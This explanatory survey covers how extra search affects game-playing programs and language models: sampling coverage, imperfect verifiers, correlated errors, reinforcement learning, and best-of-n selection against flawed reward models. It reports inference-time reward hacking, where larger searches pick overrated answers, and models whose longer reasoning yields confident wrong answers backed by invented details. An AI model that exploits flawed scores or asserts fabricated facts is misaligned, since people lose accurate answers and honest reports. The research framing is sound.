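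Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at a critical rate of 1 if c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is the search budget. For 1,000 visits that is about 8,500, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had found that 0.4 worked best in chess. The theorem therefore covers only extreme settings, but experiments showed the same effect at much lower values of c. They used 500 games for each combination of settings, up to 100,000 visits, and imperfect evaluations modelled on Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, extra search eventually made UCT's choices worse at every setting. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high c, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

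To find out how real chess compares, they used Stockfish to measure critical rates in samples of about 20,000 positions. The rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the positions. This probably overstates how unforgiving chess is, because they ignored draws and counted any change in the sign of the score as a change of result, so a move that turned a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counted as losing.

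Minimax also got worse with depth in these games at critical rates of about 0.7 and above, so averaging can't be the only cause. The experiments did not use a network to supply priors, and Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the effect occurs in real applications. They advise users to plot decision quality against search budget before relying on a longer search.

### Convergence without a deadline

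Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT eventually finds the best move if it has unlimited visits. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing, so the search returns to every move repeatedly. It eventually reaches finished games, where it uses real results instead of estimates. As the better moves receive a growing share of the visits, the averages approach the minimax values. By the same reasoning, a network-guided search should also eventually find the best move, however poor the network is, if every legal move has a prior above zero.

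The proof does not show that this will happen soon. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2007 result by Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. That case requires one excellent outcome hidden among a huge number of poor ones. It does not carry over directly to two-player games, where a winning strategy must work against every reply and so leads to many winning outcomes.

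But even outside the worst case, the selection rule can take too long to correct the network. In the example with a prior of 0.0001, suppose the move wins but its average stays at 0.5 until the search has visited it a thousand times. The thousandth visit would come after about 7 trillion visits to the position. The ten-million-visit searches against the ring attack took over an hour per move, and at that speed 7 trillion visits would take more than 80 years.

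## When does drawing more answers from a language model stop helping?

A vote, a test suite or a proof checker can judge the answers sampled from a language model, whereas a Go program uses the same network to propose moves and judge positions. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, without making the correct one easier to recognise.

### Finding a correct answer and picking it out

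Coverage is the chance that at least one of n sampled answers is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers that rarely repeat. The chance that ten attempts are all wrong is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is about 97%. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, is right far less often.

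| Answers sampled | Coverage | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Drawing more answers makes the vote slightly more accurate at first, because the scattered wrong answers become less likely to win. As more are drawn, the shares settle towards 40% for the popular wrong answer and 30% for the correct one, so the wrong answer wins almost every time. If the two shares were swapped, the vote's accuracy would approach 100%. On a test with many questions, the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of questions for which the correct answer is the model's most common one.

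### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, with the accuracy of methods for selecting one answer. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They tested three selection methods: a majority vote, a reward model (a second network that scores answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

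Extra attempts helped much more when software tests could identify a correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

Some models produce almost no correct answers, however many are drawn. Eight small models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems in a set from programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. With more attempts, another small model, Gemma-2B, increased the share it solved on the same set from 0.02% to 7.1%.

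Coverage can also overstate what a model can do. The MATH test grades only the final answer, and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters raised its coverage there from 0.27% to 57%, probably helped by many lucky guesses. Guessing explains less of the larger models' results. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to school-level problems, and found it valid for over 90% of them.

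The software results have a different weakness. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. The same tests were also used to choose and grade the fixes, so the 56% includes any wrong fix that passed them.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Let t be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability p·t and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)·f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

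p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05, a thousand attempts contain 100 correct answers, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. So 100 of the 145 accepted answers are correct, or about 69%. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts only raise the chance that at least one answer passes, from 14.5% with one attempt to 79% with ten and 99% with thirty, so accuracy levels off at about 69%.

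The ceiling is lower for harder questions, where people most need extra attempts. With the same verifier, it falls to 17% if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts and to 2% if it succeeds once in a thousand. Even if the model succeeds once in ten attempts (p = 0.1), raising the ceiling to 99% would require a verifier that accepts only about one in 900 wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise has a few original tests and a much larger set that other researchers added later. The paper used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to check which accepted solutions were correct. One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed the original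 tests because they contained only integers.

Weaker models needed more attempts to produce a passing solution, and their passing solutions were wrong more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in mid-2024.

The share of wrong solutions among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts, although each attempt was independent of the last. This is because the program tries again only after a rejection, so most exercises that reach a third attempt are hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of exercises are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt if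 the tests rejected all earlier attempts.

| Attempt | Exercise is hard | Tests accept a correct solution | Tests accept a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If the harm from accepting a wrong solution equals the benefit of accepting a correct one, the program should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In the experiments with real samples, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

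The best limit on the number of attempts varied a lot when mistakes carried only a small penalty. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong solutions grew slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. These results all depend on how few tests the exercises originally had. Better tests would raise the maximum accuracy, but it would stay below 100% as long as some wrong solutions passed.

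### Second opinions from other models

A second verifier can raise the ceiling if it makes different mistakes. In the 69% example, suppose the program requires approval from two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong answer 0.25% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 98%. If they accept the same wrong answers, the ceiling stays at 69%.

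Language models used as verifiers fall between these cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models. At that correlation, both verifiers in the example would accept 2.2% of wrong answers, for a ceiling of 83%. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07, so a weaker judge may add more independent evidence than a second strong one, although it also makes more mistakes.

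Models that answer questions directly also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models with different designs and makers.

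Models that have nothing else in common may still choose the same tempting wrong option, so they can agree more often than random choice would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead compared each pair with how often the other models in their study agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. Because texts with shared patterns compress better together, they compressed pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, correcting for length and for how often each character occurs. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Five-model groups chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, a useful but modest gain.

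Voting can do worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The votes of weaker and stronger models counted equally, which may explain part of the shortfall.

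Estimates of quantities show the same split between random and systematic error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The deviations of a model's answers from its own average on a question were practically uncorrelated, so averaging would remove them. But different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65, and faulty reference answers explained little of this. Averaging more models therefore removes much less error than it would if their biases were unrelated.

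If all the available models are wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Voting among these models, or sending each question to the most suitable one, could therefore get at most 94.8% right. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8%. Some of the 17 questions may also have wrong answer keys. Brown and colleagues found one such question in their own test, and it was the only question in that test that their larger Llama model never got "right" in 10,000 attempts.

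The 5.2% was more than twice what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Those correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. All three might fail together on one quarter of the questions, with each failing alone on one of the other quarters. Or they might never all fail together, if a different pair fails on each of three quarters and all three succeed on the fourth.

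### Proofs that a computer can check

The ceiling disappears when the verifier accepts no wrong answers (f = 0). Every accepted answer is then correct, however small p is and however many attempts failed before it. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the search only takes longer.

Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this ideal. Mathematicians write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks every step. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the small Llama 3 model solved more problems with repeated attempts at Lean proofs than GPT-4o did with a single attempt. Because Lean could reject failed proofs automatically, the full gain in coverage became a gain in solved problems.

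By 2026, AI systems were producing major mathematical results that a computer could check. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release that October of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture had been one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. It implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

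A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended claim, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof. The checker also doesn't help the model find a proof. Once verification is exact, the main limit is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Raising coverage efficiently requires a model that is more likely to produce correct solutions.

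### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or only favour known ones?

Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training on text. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training affects how much later search can find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once was about 9 percentage points higher for an original model with 32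 billion parameters than for its trained version.

An invented example shows how both results can occur together. Before training, a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%. Its average success with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but its average coverage at 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 61%. The original model has higher average coverage from nine attempts onward.

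Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, but did not give it new ones. On one competition test, the original model solved nearly every problem that a trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the models' working on school-level problems that they solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions had higher coverage than the original model throughout.

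Later studies have mostly reproduced the loss of coverage but dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell despite the gains. A few of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model with a very low success rate can also fail 256 times in a row.

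Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they varied the training problems. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise coverage. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on the harder tests. They then built a method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on two mathematics tests.

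| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After training focused on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain in coverage there comes from three problems. All of these results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters.

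Another explanation is that coverage narrows because of an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch. Applying reinforcement learning directly to it raised success both with one attempt and with 32. Coverage at 32 attempts fell only when reinforcement learning followed the imitation stage. The imitation stage cannot fully explain the earlier finding, because Yue and colleagues also saw coverage narrow in mathematics models that had skipped it. The original models in that study often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained ones, so the newer experiment may have used too few attempts to reveal a crossover.

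GRPO scores each attempt at a problem relative to the model's other attempts at it, so if they all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem and can stay stuck on it. To avoid this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend what a model solves, but some of the new ability came from the teacher that wrote the solutions.

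Ordinary reinforcement learning in these experiments therefore mostly made known solutions more likely, added a few new ones and lost some rare ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found that most of its improved method's advantage came from retaining the ability to solve problems the original model could solve. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

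## What happens when the score being maximised is wrong?

When a verifier wrongly accepts some answers, accuracy levels off as the search grows. Many searches instead give each option a numerical score and return the highest-scoring one. If that score is flawed, a larger search can return worse answers than a smaller one.

More search does damage when the score is roughly right for most answers but far too high for a few unusual ones. A larger search is more likely to find those answers, and it returns them because they have the highest scores. A purely random score doesn't have this effect, since a program that picked among its samples at random would do equally well with ten samples and with ten thousand. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found two cases close to this among 15 combinations of task and scorer. In both, the score had almost no overall correlation with quality, and quality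 stayed nearly flat between 1 and 30 samples.

### The most probable translation is often blank

Machine translation gave an early and extreme example. A neural translation model writes one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and of a final end marker. The program is supposed to find the most probable translation, but there are far too many to check one by one. It normally uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial translations, often ten, after each word.

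Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search method guaranteed to find the translation with the highest probability under the model. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore abandon any partial translation already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

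| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word only | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten kept | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was blank. To see how this can happen, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to each word of a good 20-word translation and to the end marker. The product of these 21 numbers is about 0.0006. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the blank translation is more probable than the good one.

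When a translation model wrongly assigns the highest probability to an empty translation, beam search hides the error. Stopping at once is less probable than the ten best opening words, so the program drops that option at the first step and never compares it with complete translations. Larger beams reveal part of the error. According to *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, BLEU peaks at a beam of ten and then falls as translations become too short.

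Stahlberg and Byrne tried to repair the score. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 30 to 50% as long. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length produced translations of about the right length, but exact search then scored 36.4 on the subset of sentences they could test, against 37.0 for beam search. When they made exact search match the length of the beam-search translation, it also scored 37.0, so the extra search neither helped nor hurt once length was controlled.

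### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model. The score usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

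Researchers compare searches of different sizes by measuring how far selection moves the answers from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer, then average these logarithms over the selected answers.

For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and call the rank u. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, whereas the best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). Selection therefore makes an answer of rank u likelier by that factor. Among selected answers ln u averages −1/n, so

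divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For large n this is close to ln n − 1, and each tenfold increase in samples adds about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the true gain in quality over the original model followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the score's flaws eat into the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β. The peak gain is α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2.

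| Samples (n) | Divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at 147 samples, but ten samples already give 83% of the peak gain. By about 24 million samples, the whole gain would be gone. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to about 24 million samples, so a moderate improvement in the score can make a far larger search worthwhile.

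Testing such a curve with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then used the small models to select answers and the large one to grade the selections. They chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that its prediction held at n = 60,000.

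Larger reward models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that the safe amount of search depends mainly on the reward model. The design leaves out errors made by human judges, who can prefer an answer that only looks good.

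### Accuracy that falls as samples are added

Later experiments found the same decline on questions with known answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems. They used a small reward model, OASST, to select among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

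Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used OASST to choose among 8,192 answers from another small model, Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy on school mathematics was 5.6% lower than with a single answer. They also proved that a score can be accurate on average and still fail this way. If ε is the score's typical (root-mean-square) error on the model's ordinary answers, the loss from picking the highest-scoring of n answers can grow in proportion to ε√n.

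Suppose a score is exact except that it overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer. If they do, best-of-n will probably return it.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the search as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few samples, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the larger spread wins. When correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maxima meet at about

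n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)]

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.25, the highest-scoring wrong answer tends to overtake the highest-scoring correct one at about 3,000 samples. With a spread of 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. Well beyond that point, accuracy falls towards zero. These figures are rough because the formula ignores how common correct answers are.

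Yano and colleagues used six leading open reward models to score the large collection of answers from Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling study. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

### When the gain slows, vanishes or turns into a loss

Even a score with harmless errors delivers less than it promises. Let an answer's score be its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed. Among answers with a given score, the average share of the excess over the mean that reflects real quality is

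Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When quality and error have equal variances, on average half of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. In the table below, quality and the normal error both have a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives a typical size for the largest error under a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are much more common and the chance of an error above x is 1/x².

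| Samples | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with normal errors | Largest heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 1,000 |

Normally distributed errors reduce the gain by about 29% at every budget, but the gain still grows with the budget. With the heavy-tailed errors, the best of 10,000 answers is about 4 points better than average, but the largest error is around 100 points, so the top-scoring answer nearly always has a huge error. Since the error is unrelated to quality, that answer is on average hardly better than one drawn at random.

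Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both results for a program that accepts any answer above a threshold score. If errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors' tails are heavy compared with quality's, average quality falls back to the original model's level. They also tested an open reward model on ordinary text and found that its scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that its errors have light tails too, but they doubted that the errors were independent of quality.

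Scoring errors that are independent of answer quality, however large, can't make best-of-n worse than a single sample, because a better answer is still at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. OASST's result with Phi-3-Mini therefore requires errors that favour bad answers. The larger spread of scores among wrong answers in Yano and colleagues' data is one example.

Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own curve, because it eventually fell, and independent normal noise would have made it rise forever. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

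### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, a program can stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns only once as the number of samples grows, so there is at most one peak. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using examples whose true quality is known. However, the best number of samples can differ from one prompt to the next, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know for each one.

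Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. Their program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers, and stops once it has passed the estimated turning point. On problems where standard best-of-n got worse, this raised accuracy and saved computation. On problems where accuracy kept improving, it did not improve accuracy further. The method can fail when wrong answers have the higher average score, which is also when selecting by score does the most harm.

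Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly for limiting optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They describe conditions under which a very capable system pursuing a fixed, faulty objective provably leads to catastrophe, while a suitably limited one produces valuable results. But such a limit can't raise the peak quality of the results, which depends on the score.

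### Combining several scorers

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with normal distributions, half of the selected score is real with one scorer, and 80% is real with four scorers whose errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is only 62% with four scorers and can't exceed 67% with any number. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that with unbiased scorers the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but that the average error of scorers with a common bias converges to that bias.

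*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that combining reward models trained on human preferences reduced the exploitation of flawed scores but did not end it. Several of the flaws it examined in detail survived because all the combined models rewarded the same bad feature.

### Penalising distance from the original model

Another remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the selected answers move away from what the original model would normally write. The choice of penalty matters. Suppose a one-in-a-million answer has an enormous, mistaken score, and a program returns it 1% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is then only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 for picking the better of two samples, so a penalty based on it would do little to prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed scores, a program can reach any average score this way with almost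 no divergence.

Huang and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which averages the factor by which selection raises each answer's probability, rather than the logarithm of that factor. For the same rare answer it comes to about 50, roughly 300 times the figure for picking the better of two. They proved that a method with this penalty has a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as samples are added. The table shows how Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on school mathematics changes, compared with a single answer, with up to 8,192 samples.

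| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The penalty prevented the loss with the worst reward model and made little difference with the two best. Replacing OASST with a better reward model helped far more than adding the penalty. These results use the best penalty strength for each case, which a user would have to find.

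Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the penalty for each prompt. Their method stays close to picking the highest-scoring answer when few answers score near the top of the scale, and becomes more cautious when many do. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. A simpler compromise is soft best-of-n, which picks at random but gives higher-scoring options better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates at a time. Soft best-of-n helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

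Yu and colleagues argue that penalties on the whole distribution of answers are too conservative because they also hold back good answers that are unusual. Yu and colleagues instead penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from each answer's score. With this correction, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% even with the correction.

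On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer gave 22.1% accuracy at 512 samples, twice as high as combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The score therefore lowered accuracy on those tasks even after the correction. On school mathematics, including it still raised accuracy by about a point.

### What a better score costs

Training the reward model on more human comparisons raises the peak itself, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. Their theory limits the true gain to roughly

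√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the search is allowed. The measured peaks followed the predicted √ln M closely, although for the smallest scorer a plain ln M fitted almost as well.

Once the divergence K exceeds ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further search brings no more gain. Because best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, the number of samples worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to M. The gain grows much more slowly. If it is proportional to √ln M, increasing M from 600 to 360,000 raises it by only about 41%.

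## Which mistakes does longer reasoning leave unchanged?

A language model can use its search budget on one long chain of reasoning instead of drawing many answers and scoring them. Some companies let users choose an effort level or set a limit on reasoning tokens. With open models, researchers can cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, or make it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Longer reasoning helps most when the model already has all the information it needs and only has to work out what follows from it.

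### Facts the model never learned

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by thinking about it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". They counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

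Longer reasoning hardly changed most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost the same accuracy on all three question sets. GPT-5 gained a few percentage points between low and medium effort on questions that combine several facts, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024. The lower limit had often cut them off before they finished, and raising the limit again to 2,048 brought no further gain.

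Longer reasoning mainly changed how often the models tested gave an answer instead of declining, and wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, wrong answers rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for the open model gpt-oss-20b. About 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", backed by invented details. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but refusals replaced 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared.

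Zhao, Hooi and Ng also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stays level. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final answer. The model produces all its reasoning from M and the question, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then limits accuracy to at most

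(I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

with the information measured in bits. Picking out one of 365 birthdays takes about 8.5 bits. If the model has no information about any of them, the formula allows an accuracy of at most 12%, although guessing would get only 0.3% right. If the model has learned 35% of the birthdays and nothing about the others, it has 3 bits per person on average, and the limit is 47%. The limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on the number of reasoning tokens. It applies to facts that no pattern connects. When a question contains clues, such as a surname that suggests a country, reasoning can still help.

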